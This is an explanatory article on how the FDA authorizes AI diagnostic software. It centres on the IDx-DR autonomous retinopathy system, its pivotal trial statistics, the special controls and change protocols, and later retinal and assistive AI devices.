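# FDA authorization of autonomous diagnostic AI and predetermined change control plans

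## What does the FDA decide when it authorizes a diagnostic device?

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medical devices companies may sell in the United States, and a growing share of those devices is software. In 2018 the agency authorized IDx-DR, the first AI system to report a diagnosis without a clinician reading the image. Since the end of 2022, US law has let the agency approve some of a manufacturer's changes to a device in advance, through a document called a predetermined change control plan (PCCP). Both steps build on a system of device classes and premarket reviews that dates back to 1976.

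IDx-DR screens for diabetic retinopathy, diabetic damage to the small blood vessels of the retina that can cause blindness. Patients often miss screening because the early disease causes no symptoms and the examination usually requires a separate trip to an eye specialist.

### When software is a medical device

The legal definition of a device in the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) depends mostly on the article's intended purpose. A device is an instrument, machine or similar article intended for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease, or for affecting the body's structure or function. It must not work mainly through chemical action or by being metabolized, since that is how drugs work.

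Congress later removed some decision-support software from this definition. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains the four conditions a program must meet, all of them, to be exempt. The program must not analyze a medical image or a signal such as a heart trace. It must work from ordinary medical information, such as lab results and clinical notes, and it must support a health professional's decision. The professional must also be able to check the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely mainly on the program.

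Software that reads images for disease is a device, however modest its role, because it fails the first condition for exclusion from the device definition. A program that drafts a summary from a radiologist's written findings can fall outside FDA regulation, but not if it also analyzes the scan. A program that scans retinas to unlock a door is not a device because it is not used for a medical purpose.

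### Classes and routes to market

The FDA has sorted devices into about 1,700 generic types and assigned each type to one of three classes by risk (*Classify Your Medical Device*). An eye chart is in class I, the lowest-risk class, and a camera for photographing the eye is in class II. Class III holds life-sustaining devices, implants, and others that could pose an unreasonable risk of illness or injury. Piermatteo's FDA training slides, *How is My Medical Device Classified?*, put 35% of devices in class I, 53% in class II and 9% in class III, with the rest unclassified.

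Devices in every class are subject to "general controls", which are baseline duties such as registering the factory, labeling the product honestly and reporting injuries. Class II adds special controls, which are binding requirements that the FDA writes for one type of device. For example, one special control for software that diagnoses retinal disease requires the maker to provide a training program on taking good pictures. The full list is in the eCFR's *Title 21*, the online edition of the federal device regulations.

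A device's class largely determines its route to market. Most class II devices and some class I devices need a submission called a 510(k), named after a section of the governing statute. Many simple products, such as elastic bandages, need no submission. In a 510(k), the maker shows that the new device is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, meaning a device already legally on sale. According to the FDA's *How to Study and Market Your Device*, the comparison covers intended use, technological characteristics and, where needed, performance tests. A company with a new program for finding diabetic retinopathy could name an older retinopathy program as its predicate. The FDA would then decide whether the new program is as safe and effective as the older one.

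By law, a new type of device with no predicate falls into class III automatically, whatever its actual risk, as the FDA notes in *Regulatory Controls*. The De Novo route lets low- and moderate-risk devices move to a lower class. The maker has to show that general controls, with special controls if necessary, give reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective. If the FDA agrees, it creates a new device type in class I or II and sets the controls for it. According to FDA training slides, the newly authorized device can then serve as a predicate. Later makers of the same type of device therefore need only a 510(k), while the first has to make the full De Novo case. The FDA's *TPLC* database lists 510(k) equivalence decisions for retinopathy software from AEYE Health and Digital Diagnostics.

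Premarket approval (PMA), the route for class III devices, is the most demanding. The maker must supply valid scientific evidence that the device is safe and effective for its intended use; showing equivalence to a predicate is not enough. The FDA "clears" a 510(k), "grants" a De Novo request and "approves" a PMA, and "authorize" covers all three.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A decade of review in global regulation and research*, count 1,016 FDA authorizations of AI devices by October 2024, most of them in radiology and most through 510(k)s, the comparative route. The yearly number rose from 6 in 2015 to 223 in 2023.

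The FDA judges a device for a stated use. The intended use is the device's general purpose, and the indications for use narrow it. The FDA gives the example of a scalpel, which is intended to cut tissue but may be labeled for the narrower indication of making incisions in the cornea. Indications for software can be very narrow. Innolitics' *K203629* (2021), a private firm's copy of an FDA record, gives those for Digital Diagnostics' retinopathy program. The program is for adults with diabetes who have not already been diagnosed with retinopathy, it uses images from one model of camera, and it reports a single finding, "more than mild" disease. The FDA found one version of the program acceptable for those patients on that equipment, which is a narrower judgment than finding the algorithm good at reading retinas in general.

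### Measuring accuracy

Much of the evidence for a diagnostic device consists of its sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity is the share of diseased patients whom the test flags, and specificity is the share of healthy patients whom it clears. Measuring either one requires a reference standard, an independent diagnosis against which the maker scores the device, so an error in that diagnosis makes the score wrong too. For a device that detects misaligned eyes, the FDA suggests using a comprehensive examination by an eye doctor as the reference standard.

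*From X-Rays to AI*, a guide to US radiology regulation, reports test results for BriefCase, a program that flags chest X-rays showing signs of a collapsed lung. The test set held 139 films with the condition and 480 without. Sensitivity was 94.2%, which works out to 131 films caught and 8 missed. Specificity was 90.8%, or 436 films correctly cleared and 44 false alarms. The 95% confidence interval for sensitivity, the range of true values reasonably compatible with the result, ran from 89.9% to 97.8%, which is fairly wide because sensitivity was measured on only 139 films.

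Neither number gives the chance that a particular flag is right, which also depends on how common the condition is. In the test set, 131 of the 175 flagged films were true cases, about three in four. But more than a fifth of all the films in that set showed the condition, far more than a general clinic would see. If only 2% of 10,000 films showed it, the program would catch about 188 of the 200 true cases and raise about 900 false alarms, so about one flag in six would be right. The share of flags that are right is called the positive predictive value, and the share of all-clears that are right is the negative predictive value. For retinal software, the FDA requires makers to evaluate both, along with sensitivity and specificity, and to give a confidence interval for each.

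Sensitivity also trades off against specificity. A typical image classifier produces a score, and the maker picks the cut-off above which a score counts as disease. Lowering the cut-off detects more disease but also produces more false alarms, without changing the underlying model.

### The rule on changes, and why retraining strains it

Test results like these describe one version of a program. If the maker changes the program, a federal regulation, 21 CFR 807.81(a)(3), requires a new 510(k) for any change that "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device" and for any major change of intended use. Devices authorized through De Novo generally come under the same rule. The threshold is lower for PMA devices. With some exceptions, any change that affects safety or effectiveness needs a supplement to the original application, even if the effect isn't significant.

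Many software changes do not require a new 510(k). The FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017) works through dozens of hypothetical cases. For a pure security patch or a larger font on a sterilizer's display, the maker only needs to document the change in its own files. In another case, the maker of an intensive care monitor that sounds an alarm for life-threatening heart rhythms enhances the detection algorithm, which alters its sensitivity and specificity. That change requires a new 510(k) even though it is meant as an improvement, because the FDA counts significant effects whether they are beneficial or harmful.

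If the maker's risk assessment finds that a change could have a significant effect, the company must file a new 510(k) even if the device then passes all its routine tests. It also cannot avoid filing by making a series of small changes, because it must compare each new version with the device the FDA last reviewed, not with the previous release. A company cannot amend an existing 510(k) to cover a new change. As the FDA explains in *Is a new 510(k) required for a modification to the device?*, a change that the existing clearance does not cover needs a new submission. The company may not sell the changed device until the FDA clears it.

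This is tolerable for a product that changes every few years, but it fits machine learning badly. Developers retrain a model by fitting it again on new data, often to correct mistakes found in use or to make it work with a new scanner. They usually want to improve sensitivity or specificity, so a worthwhile retraining tends to resemble the heart-monitor case.

The effects of retraining are also hard to confine. The FDA observes that when engineers build software in separate modules, a change to one part is less likely to disturb another. A neural network has little of that protection, because retraining can change every weight at once. The new version may do better on average but worse for some group of patients, so the FDA has good reason to review it again. But repeated reviews give a company that can retrain every month a good reason to save its improvements for one large submission, and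 in the meantime patients get the older and perhaps worse model.

Manufacturers can keep versions distinct by locking a model, so that it gives the same output for the same input until they release a new version. An unlocked model can keep learning in use and update itself automatically, which the FDA calls "continuous learning". Zhang and colleagues report that China's regulator requires developers to lock self-learning algorithms once they are on the market and to apply again before changing them. Locking makes it clear which version the test results describe, but it doesn't reduce the number of submissions when new versions come often.

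### Who acts on the output

The FDA can treat two programs as different devices even if they contain the same algorithm. For example, a network might analyze a chest X-ray and produce a single score for the likelihood of a collapsed lung.

A hospital could use the score for triage, moving high-scoring films to the front of the radiologist's queue. Under the eCFR definition, triage software may not remove any film from the queue, and normal care remains the default for every patient. Innolitics's copy of the record for one such product, Lunit INSIGHT CXR Triage, includes the limitation that clinicians should not base decisions on its results alone. If a triage program misses a case, a radiologist still reads the film in its ordinary turn.

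If the same score instead appears beside the image while the radiologist is reading it, the software is assisting the reader. The FDA has separate device types for programs that mark suspicious spots, programs that characterize a lesion and programs that do both, but in all of them the clinician makes the diagnosis. A miss by the software does harm if the radiologist also misses the finding, or if a negative result leads the radiologist to look less carefully.

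The score could also go straight into a report that says "no collapsed lung". The software would then be autonomous, meaning that staff act on its output without a clinician first interpreting the image. The network and its sensitivity would be the same, but a patient whose collapsed lung it misses may now go home untreated.

According to *From X-Rays to AI*, most computer-aided detection and diagnosis devices that the FDA has authorized support a decision and are not the primary means of diagnosis. This distinction depends on how the maker intends people to use the product, but a hurried clinician may simply accept the product's output. When the FDA decides which software is exempt from regulation, it similarly assumes that a professional facing a time-critical decision is unlikely to have time to check the basis for a recommendation.

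Retinal diagnostic software is in class II, like the triage and reading aids, so autonomy does not by itself put a device in class III. The required evidence does differ. The maker of a triage tool must show effective triage, for instance that urgent films reach a doctor sooner. The maker of a reading aid must show that clinicians read better with it than without it, and must also report how the software performs alone. Retinal diagnostic software may have no reader to assist, so the case for it depends on the program's own sensitivity and specificity. Its maker must also measure how much the results vary with the camera and its operator, which matters more when no specialist will look at the picture afterwards.

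## How did the first autonomous diagnostic system get authorized?

The FDA received the De Novo request for IDx-DR on January 12, 2018, and granted it 89 days later, on April 11. The applicant, IDx of Coralville, Iowa, now operates as Digital Diagnostics. The product is now called LumineticsCore, the name used in *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases real-world specialist clinic productivity in a cluster-randomized trial*. The FDA explained its reasons in a decision summary, which Innolitics' *IDx-DR* reproduces. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports the trial behind the decision.

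The FDA's involvement began before the 89 days, when it advised on the trial's design, endpoints and statistics. It had also designated IDx-DR a Breakthrough Device, a status for products that could improve the diagnosis or treatment of life-threatening or irreversibly debilitating disease. *AI Device Uncovers Diabetes-Related Eye Issues* (2018), an FDA press release reprinted by R&D World, explains that the designation gives a company intensive guidance during development and a faster review.

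### From photograph to result

A primary care doctor's office can perform an IDx-DR examination during an ordinary visit. A staff member photographs each eye twice with a Topcon NW400 retinal camera. One picture centers on the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye, and the other on the fovea, the point of sharpest vision. A program on the office computer sends the four pictures to a server.

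An image-quality algorithm checks the field of view, focus, color and exposure. If the pictures aren't good enough, the operator retakes them. In the trial, after three failed attempts, the operator widened the patient's pupils with eye drops and could then try three more times. About 65% of patients needed only one set of pictures, and about 24% needed the drops.

Once the pictures pass, a second algorithm checks them for disease. It has separate detectors for the signs that eye doctors look for, including microaneurysms (tiny bulges in the blood vessels), hemorrhages and fatty deposits called exudates. Most of the detectors are neural networks that IDx trained on more than a million small patches of retinal images. IDx separately trained another algorithm to combine their outputs into one finding. The diagnosis takes about 20 seconds, according to the University of Iowa's *FDA's first clearance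 of AI for autonomous detection of diabetic retinopathy* (2018).

The doctor then receives either a positive result, which reads "more than mild diabetic retinopathy detected: refer to an eye care professional", or a negative result, with an instruction to rescreen the patient in 12 months. The cut-off is "more than mild" because the American Academy of Ophthalmology recommends annual follow-up for people with mild retinopathy or none, and evaluation for possible treatment for people with anything worse. A finer grading would therefore not change what a primary care doctor does.

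Some patients get no result because their images never pass the quality check. Under the FDA's labeling, the clinic should retest or refer them at once, because the cause of the poor image, such as a cataract, may itself need medical attention.

The doctor still has to pass on the result and arrange the referral, but nobody in the office has to interpret the retinal images. The FDA claimed only that no clinician has to interpret the image or the results. Someone still has to take the pictures, and for that reason *With an eye to AI and autonomous diagnosis* (Keane and Topol, 2018) objected that the system isn't really autonomous. Under this arrangement, the manufacturer, Digital Diagnostics, assumes liability for the AI's performance, as its representatives write in the commentary *Diagnosing Diabetic Retinopathy With Artificial Intelligence*.

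### The trial

Between January and July 2017 the trial enrolled 900 adults at 10 primary care practices around the United States. All had diabetes, but none had a previous diagnosis of retinopathy or symptoms such as blurred vision. Existing staff at the practices operated the cameras, and they had to attest that they had never photographed an eye. They received four hours of training at the start and none afterwards. Professional photographers would probably have taken better pictures, but the trial would then have shown less about how the system performs in a family doctor's office.

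IDx paid for the trial, and its founder, the ophthalmologist Michael Abràmoff, was the principal investigator. To limit the company's influence, an outside contractor locked the software before the first patient enrolled and kept IDx from accessing the system or its results until the data were final. Neither the people grading the eyes nor the statistical team saw the software's outputs.

For the reference standard, a certified photographer used a different camera during the same visit to take stereoscopic pictures of each patient's eyes, covering more than twice the area of retina that IDx-DR analyzed. The photographer also took an optical coherence tomography (OCT) scan, which measures the thickness of the retina. The images went to the Wisconsin Fundus Photograph Reading Center, which has long graded eyes for major diabetes trials. Three readers there scored each patient's photographs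 on the ETDRS scale, the standard research scale for retinopathy, and the majority decided the score. A patient counted as having more than mild disease if the worse eye reached level 35 on the scale or showed macular edema, a swelling at the center of the retina.

The comparison was demanding because the readers could see disease outside the area shown in the software's images. In an earlier laboratory study, where experts graded the same images the software analyzed, an almost identical version of the system reached a sensitivity of 97%. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the trial's lower sensitivity mainly to the wider reference photographs, the better photographers who took them, and a less selected group of patients.

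The main analysis covered 819 people. The reading center found more than mild disease in 198 of them. IDx-DR flagged 173 of those and missed 25, a sensitivity of 87.4%. It cleared 556 of the other 621 and wrongly flagged 65, a specificity of 89.5%. Specificity was higher in people over 65, probably because younger retinas have a shiny membrane that can look like exudates. Sex, race and ethnicity made no significant difference to either measure.

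IDx-DR flagged every patient at level 43 or above, including all 16 with proliferative retinopathy, the advanced form in which fragile new vessels grow. Almost all of the 25 patients it missed must therefore have been at level 35, the mildest level that counted as a case. The system did less well on swelling that only the OCT scan could reliably show, flagging 16 of the 19 people whose scans showed swelling at the very center of the retina. Keane and Topol caution that the trial had too few patients with severe disease to support firm conclusions about them.

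No eye doctors examined the same patients. Abràmoff and colleagues cite three earlier studies in which ophthalmologists, looking into the eye with a lens and a light, found 33%, 34% and 73% of cases as judged by the same grading scale. Those studies involved different patients, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that the system's 87% is respectable next to a routine eye examination, and that the reading center's standard is stricter than that of the examinations most patients get.

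### How firmly the system passed

IDx and the FDA agreed in advance on thresholds of 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity, and IDx-DR exceeded both. The formal statistical test that determined the trial's success was easier to pass. It required the data to rule out a true sensitivity below 75% and a true specificity below 77.5%, each with a one-sided error rate of 2.5%. The planners assumed the higher figures when they calculated how many patients they needed.

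The difference matters for sensitivity, which the trial's main statistical model estimated at 87.2%, with a 95% confidence interval from 81.8% to 91.2%. The whole interval lies above 75%, so the system passed the formal test. But the interval also includes values below 85%, as Keane and Topol pointed out, so the trial did not establish that the true figure exceeds 85%. There is no such doubt about specificity, because its whole interval lies above 82.5%.

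The planners wanted at least 149 patients with more than mild disease, but early recruitment found too few. The protocol included a plan for this, and partway through the trial the statistician, who could not see any results, switched recruitment toward people with poorly controlled diabetes. Researchers call this enrichment. These patients had high fasting blood sugar or an HbA1c, a blood marker of average sugar over recent months, above 9%. Of the 819 people in the main analysis, 319 came from the enriched recruitment. Of those 319, 101 (32%) had more than mild disease, compared with 97 (19%) of the other 500.

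Enrichment makes a trial affordable, but it can make a test look better than it is if the extra patients have more advanced disease, which is easier to spot. The planned correction for enrichment raised specificity only slightly, from 89.5% to 90.7%. The records conflict on sensitivity. The FDA's summary describes the 87.2% as corrected for enrichment, while Abràmoff and colleagues write that they planned no such correction. They found no significant link between a patient's HbA1c and the chance that the system would catch the disease, which is somewhat reassuring, though 198 cases is a small sample for detecting such a link.

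### Patients without a usable result

Of the 900 people enrolled, 892 completed all the procedures, and the main analysis left out 73 of these. For 40 of them the reading center had no complete grading. For the other 33 the software gave no result. (The FDA's summary uses these counts in one place and 35 and 38 in another.)

The 73 people left out of the analysis differed systematically from those included. Nearly half had a lens that was clouded or that the readers could not grade, compared with a tenth of those included. Black patients made up 47% of those left out and 28% of those included. Abràmoff and colleagues report no significant difference by race, but a gap that wide would rarely arise by chance in groups of this size.

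Forty of the missing patients had no reference grading, so nobody knows whether the software was right about them. Abràmoff and colleagues therefore calculated a worst case in which it was wrong about all of them. Sensitivity then falls to 80.7%, with a confidence interval from 76.7% to 84.2%. That still passes the formal test at 75%, but the whole interval is below the 85% threshold.

All 33 people whose pictures the software rejected had a reference grading, which showed more than mild disease in 10 of them. Counting those 10 as misses gives a sensitivity of 173 out of 208, or 83.2%. A later FDA record, Innolitics' *IDx-DR v2.3*, contains a similar calculation by the manufacturer, but with 31 rejected patients, 5 of whom had the disease. With those counts, sensitivity is 85.2% and specificity is 85.9%. Neither document explains the discrepancy.

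However, counting a rejected exam as a miss is arguably too harsh. A clinic that follows the label refers the patient to an eye specialist if the retest also fails, just as it would after a positive result. If clinics do this, the trial paper's counts imply that 183 of 208 diseased patients would be referred (88.0%) and 556 of the 644 others would not (86.3%). Unreadable images would then mostly lead to extra referrals rather than missed disease.

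### How often a positive result is right

In the trial, IDx-DR gave 238 positive results, of which 173 were correct, so its positive predictive value was 72.7%. Of its 581 negative results, 556 were correct, or 95.7%. Enrichment had raised the share of patients with the disease to about 24%. The positive predictive value at any other prevalence follows from this formula:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

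If 10% of patients have the disease, true positives make up 0.874 × 0.10, or 0.0874, of everyone screened, and false positives make up 0.105 × 0.90, or 0.0945. Dividing 0.0874 by the sum of the two gives 48%, so a positive result is right about half the time. The table shows what would happen to 1,000 patients at the trial's overall prevalence, at the prevalence among patients recruited without enrichment, and at 10%.

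| Share with disease | Correctly flagged | Missed | False alarms | Correctly cleared | Positives that are right | Negatives that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24% (whole trial) | 211 | 31 | 79 | 679 | 73% | 96% |
| 19% (without enrichment) | 170 | 24 | 84 | 722 | 67% | 97% |
| 10% | 87 | 13 | 94 | 806 | 48% | 98% |

These figures assume that sensitivity and specificity are the same in every group. Sensitivity may be lower in groups where disease is less common, because their cases may also be milder, and the system's misses were concentrated among milder cases.

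A test that is wrong about half of its positives is a reasonable basis for a referral, though it would be a poor one for laser treatment. A patient with a false positive sees an eye specialist, who examines the eye properly before anyone treats it. The FDA also noted that people with diabetes are supposed to have an eye examination every year, so a false positive only sends them to an appointment they should already have had. The agency's main worry about false alarms was that clinicians might start to ignore them. At 10% prevalence, the system would refer 181 patients out of 1,000, and the specialists would find disease in 87 of them. Without the test, the specialists would have to examine all 1,000 to find the same 87.

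Missed cases are the more serious problem. Of the 100 people with disease, 13 would go home with a negative result. The share of negative results that are correct is high partly because prevalence is only 10%, and a test that called everyone healthy would be right 90% of the time. The FDA wrote that the system's accuracy makes the risk from false negatives low, but its argument also depends on retinopathy usually progressing slowly, so that a patient missed this year can be caught at the next screening.

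That second chance probably comes from the disease getting worse rather than from a better photograph. In a separate study for the FDA, 24 people each had the complete examination 10 times, with three operators and two cameras. For 23 of the 24, every usable set of pictures gave the same result. The system would therefore probably miss the same early case again the next day.

The FDA also assumed that patients would keep seeing their eye doctors as usual, who would catch some of the cases the device missed. This assumption is in tension with the case for the device, since by the agency's own estimate about half of people with diabetes don't see an eye doctor every year. A test that catches 87% of cases is a large gain for someone who would otherwise have had no examination, but it could be a loss for someone who skips a specialist appointment because of a negative result. The trial could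 not measure how many patients would fall into each group.

The trial also didn't measure whether patients kept their sight. Keane and Topol compare the situation with computer-aided detection for mammograms, which the FDA approved in 1998. By 2008 radiologists were using it on 74% of screening mammograms in Medicare, the US public insurance program for older people. A large study later concluded that it did not improve diagnostic accuracy. The comparison isn't exact, because those programs assisted a human reader and IDx-DR works without one. But it shows that a product can become widely used on evidence of technical performance before anyone tests whether it benefits patients.

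### Limits on use

The labeling limits the system to patients for whom the FDA's reasoning holds. They must be at least 22 years old and have no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. The system should not be used on people with persistent vision loss, blurred vision or floaters, or on people whose eyes have been treated with lasers, injections or surgery, because they need a specialist whatever the software reports. Pregnant women are also excluded because retinopathy can progress very rapidly in pregnancy, so it would be dangerous to tell them to come back in a year after a negative result.

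Such restrictions can be hard to apply. Keane and Topol observe that people with diabetic eye disease often miss appointments and may not know which treatments they have had. A clinic could therefore unknowingly screen someone the label excludes.

The system also reports only diabetic retinopathy, including macular edema, whereas an eye doctor checking a retina for signs of diabetes may notice other problems. In the trial, 11 people had an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, and the system gave 6 of them a negative result. Another 26 had deposits or pigment loss of the kind seen in age-related macular degeneration, and 13 of them received a negative result. Abràmoff and colleagues estimate that about 2 of the 819 patients might have had glaucoma and received no referral. The label therefore states that the system does not screen for glaucoma, and the FDA advised patients to have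 complete eye examinations at ages 40 and 60 in any case.

The authorization covers one model of camera, which cost about $18,000 at the time. Another camera could produce images with different colors, sharpness or field of view, and the trial provides no evidence on how the algorithm would handle those differences. Because no specialist looks at the images, nobody in the room would probably notice if the algorithm handled them badly.

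Under these limits, the software gives only a yes-or-no result for one slowly progressing disease, in people not yet known to have it. At worst, a positive result leads to an unnecessary appointment. The FDA did not have to decide whether software can replace an eye doctor, and nothing in its summary suggests that the agency thought it could.

### The special controls

With the grant, the FDA created a new type of class II device, the "retinal diagnostic software device", at 21 CFR 886.1100. The text in eCFR's *Subpart B—Diagnostic Devices* sets six special controls for it:

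1. Software documentation based on a full analysis of hazards, covering the algorithms, the camera's effect on performance, cybersecurity, and what happens when a component fails.
2. Clinical data on accuracy under the expected conditions of use.
3. A training program on taking good pictures.
4. Testing of whether that training works.
5. A protocol on later technical changes.
6. Labeling with instructions, a summary of the trial results, and warnings that the device gives only a screening diagnosis and that patients need follow-up care.

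The controls require every later maker of the same type of device to do much of what IDx had done. For example, IDx had tested its operator training on novices, aiming for them to get four usable pictures from at least 80% of patients. In the trial, they did so for about 96%.

The FDA linked each control to a risk. Training, testing of that training, and labeling address the risk that operators will submit poor images. Clinical testing, software checks, and the protocol on technical changes address the risk of false positives and false negatives. The agency evidently saw future updates as one way an accurate device could start to give wrong answers.

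### A boundary for later changes

The fifth control requires the maker to write a protocol describing the "level of change in device technical specifications" that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A company normally makes that judgment at each update, but here it must make at least part of it before the FDA decides whether to authorize the device.

IDx's protocol covered algorithm changes that would alter the number of false positives or false negatives. If a change exceeded a specified level, the company would need a new 510(k) before selling the updated version. Innolitics' copy of the FDA's summary does not give that level, so an outsider can't tell whether, say, a one-point loss of specificity would have required a new 510(k).

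The FDA was already asking for a written limit on the changes the company could make without returning for review more than four years before Congress created PCCPs. Unlike a PCCP, the 2018 protocol gave no advance permission for significant changes, which still had to go through an ordinary review.

The regulation's wording suggests ambitions beyond the locked algorithm tested in the trial. It defines the device type as software with an "adaptive algorithm", without explaining the term. The FDA also wrote that IDx would make future improvements to the algorithm "under a consistent medically relevant framework". This presumably meant keeping the design in which separate detectors look for known signs of disease, though this isn't explicit in the summary.

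The first of two later clearances, in June 2021, covered an update that mainly changed the program clinic staff use. It added step-by-step guidance, a training mode and a dark display. According to the clearance record in Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, the company supplied software and usability tests but no new clinical data, on the ground that the changes did not affect diagnostic performance.

The second update replaced the image-quality algorithm. The company applied in September 2021, and the FDA cleared the new version almost nine months later, in June 2022. The company tested the new version on stored pictures from the 2017 trial instead of running another one. The new version could analyze the first set of pictures for 552 of 850 patients, up from 533 with the original version. On the final set, after any retakes and eye drops, it could analyze pictures for 809 patients, down from 819 with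 the original.

The new version found 171 cases, while the old one had found 173. Sensitivity among patients who got a result still rose slightly, from 87.4% to 87.7%, because the new quality check rejected exams from a few more patients with disease, which excluded them from the calculation. When the company counted every rejected exam as an error, sensitivity fell from 85.2% to 84.2%.

These differences are small, and the test was somewhat unfair to the new version. In 2017 the operators had stopped taking pictures as soon as they had ones that passed the old quality check. In a clinic, an operator whose picture failed the new check would take another, which might well pass, but the stored pictures could not be retaken. The FDA accepted the two versions as substantially equivalent. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes a new trial with patients,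 which the company ran at eight primary care sites in 2023 for a later system with a handheld camera that takes one picture per eye.

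## What else may diagnose without a clinician, and how have these systems performed in use?

By July 2026, four companies had FDA authorization to sell software that detects diabetic retinopathy without a clinician reading the images. Innolitics' *PIB · Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Device* lists eight authorizations under the device type that the FDA created for IDx-DR, all for diabetic retinopathy. They are the original De Novo grant, three 510(k) clearances for systems from new companies, and four for changes to systems already on sale.

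| Decision | System | What was new | Main clinical evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2018 | IDx-DR | First of its type | Trial, 819 people analyzed |
| August 2020 | EyeArt | Second company; a separate finding for vision-threatening disease | Trial, 655 people |
| June 2021 | IDx-DR | New program for clinic staff | None; usability tests only |
| June 2022 | IDx-DR v2.3 | New image-quality algorithm | Stored pictures from the 2017 trial |
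| November 2022 | AEYE-DS | Third company; one picture per eye is enough | Study with a tabletop camera |
| June 2023 | EyeArt v2.2.0 | New image-quality module and one more camera | Study of 246 people, plus stored pictures |
| April 2024 | AEYE-DS | Handheld camera | Two trials, 317 and 362 people |
| July 2026 | iPredict-DR | Fourth company | Trial, 871 people analyzed |

### The later retinal systems

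Eyenuk started its EyeArt trial before any predicate existed and designed it to support a De Novo request. By the time Eyenuk filed in March 2020, it could name IDx-DR as its predicate and use the easier 510(k) route. EyeArt uses a different algorithm from IDx-DR. It gives a result for each eye instead of each patient, and it reports vision-threatening disease (severe or proliferative retinopathy, or macular edema) as well as "more than mild" disease. The FDA accepted that neither the per-eye results nor the added disease category changed the intended use.

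The trial enrolled 942 people, but the analysis for the FDA covered 655. Eyenuk excluded 122 people from retina specialists' clinics and 96 with a recorded history of retinopathy, among others, to better match the patients on the proposed label. Innolitics reproduces the results in four groups, split by type of clinic and by whether the sites could favor high-risk patients. Across the four groups, EyeArt flagged 168 of 178 eyes with more than mild disease (94%) and cleared 922 of 1,068 eyes without it (86%). The group most like everyday screening, people enrolled in order of arrival at primary care clinics, had only 45 people and 11 diseased eyes. EyeArt flagged all 11, but with so few eyes, the lower bound of the confidence interval is 74%.

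EyeArt is good at ruling out vision-threatening disease but poor at confirming it. Across the four groups, it detected 38 of the 41 eyes with such disease, and only 3 of its 1,105 negative results were wrong. But it flagged 125 eyes, fewer than a third of them correctly. A clinic that used the flag to decide who needs an urgent appointment would give most of those appointments to patients who didn't need them.

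Eyenuk also had three operators photograph the same eyes. The "more than mild" result was the same across all three sets of pictures for about 90% of eyes. For the other 10% or so, the result varied with the operator or the particular picture.

AEYE Health's AEYE-DS received its first clearance in November 2022, for use with the same Topcon tabletop camera as IDx-DR. Its sensitivity was 93% and its specificity 91%. In January 2024 the company applied to add a handheld camera, the Optomed Aurora. According to the application, the detection algorithm is identical to the cleared one. AEYE still ran two new trials, with operators who had never photographed an eye and an independent reading center to grade the patients.

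According to the FDA (2024) clearance summary, sensitivity was 92% in one trial and 93% in the other, and specificity was 94% and 89%. About 99% of patients got a result, and roughly nine in ten needed no eye drops. Neither trial used enriched recruitment, so only about 12% of participants, or around 40 people per trial, had the disease. The sensitivity estimates are therefore imprecise, with intervals from about 80% to 97%. The positive predictive values, 68% and 53%, are more realistic than those from enriched trials and close to the values calculated for IDx-DR at a similar prevalence.

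The newest system is iPredict-DR, from iHealthScreen of New York, which the FDA cleared on July 2, 2026 for use with an iCare camera. Innolitics reports a sensitivity of 85.6% and a specificity of 91.8% among 871 people. That sensitivity corresponds to detecting the disease in 184 of the 215 patients who had it and missing 31. The intended operator is a clinician or assistant with no more than half an hour of self-training, while IDx gave its trial operators four hours of training. If the pictures are too poor to analyze, the program recommends a referral.

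These figures don't support a ranking of the four systems, because Eyenuk counted eyes where the others counted patients, some trials sought out high-risk patients and others didn't, and the AEYE trials contained few cases. Still, accuracy appears to have barely changed in eight years, since iPredict-DR performs about as well as IDx-DR did in 2017. The 510(k) route requires only equivalence to a predicate device, and iHealthScreen's predicate was the 2021 version of IDx-DR.

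### Outside the eye

In other fields, the FDA's recent authorizations leave the diagnosis to a clinician, even for the products closest to autonomous diagnosis. An exception would be easy to miss, because the agency's public list of AI devices doesn't mark which ones are autonomous.

Radiology has the most AI devices and the most obvious candidates for autonomous diagnosis. In September 2026 DeepHealth announced clearance of a chest X-ray program built on a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data and then adapted to particular tasks. The FDA cleared it as computer-aided detection, which means it marks suspected abnormalities for someone else to judge (Imaging Technology News, *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth*, 2026). The same company's mammography program, Saige-Dx, received a new clearance in June 2026, and FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* record lists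 it under "computer assisted" detection and diagnosis. Clairity's Allix5, which received a De Novo in May 2025, estimates a woman's risk of future breast cancer from a mammogram. No radiologist could do this by eye, but the device's stated purpose excludes detecting or diagnosing cancer, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiology drives July FDA AI-enabled medical device update*.

Some of the assistive programs come close to giving a diagnosis. Innolitics' *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos*, which covers 86 AI authorizations from April to June 2026, includes neuropacs, a program that sorts MRI scans between two easily confused brain diseases that resemble Parkinson's. Neurologists and neuroradiologists use its report to tell the diseases apart. According to Innolitics' *The First AI Otoscope* (2026), TytoCare's software for ear examinations gained a De Novo in April 2026. It detects a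 bulging eardrum, which is a sign of ear infection, but does not diagnose the infection.

Doctors also keep the decision in pathology and skin cancer. IntuitionLabs describes Paige Prostate Detect as the first FDA-authorized AI to help pathologists read digitized prostate slides. *AI/ML in Digital Pathology and the Software-as-an-IVD Paradigm*, from Innolitics, mentions Ibex's Galen Second Read, which the FDA cleared in 2025 and which, as its name suggests, provides a second read. For skin cancer, the FDA granted a De Novo in January 2024 to DermaSensor, a handheld probe that shines light on a suspicious mole. It helps family doctors decide whether to refer a patient, and the FDA authorized it as an "adjunctive" device, meaning that it adds to the doctor's own examination.

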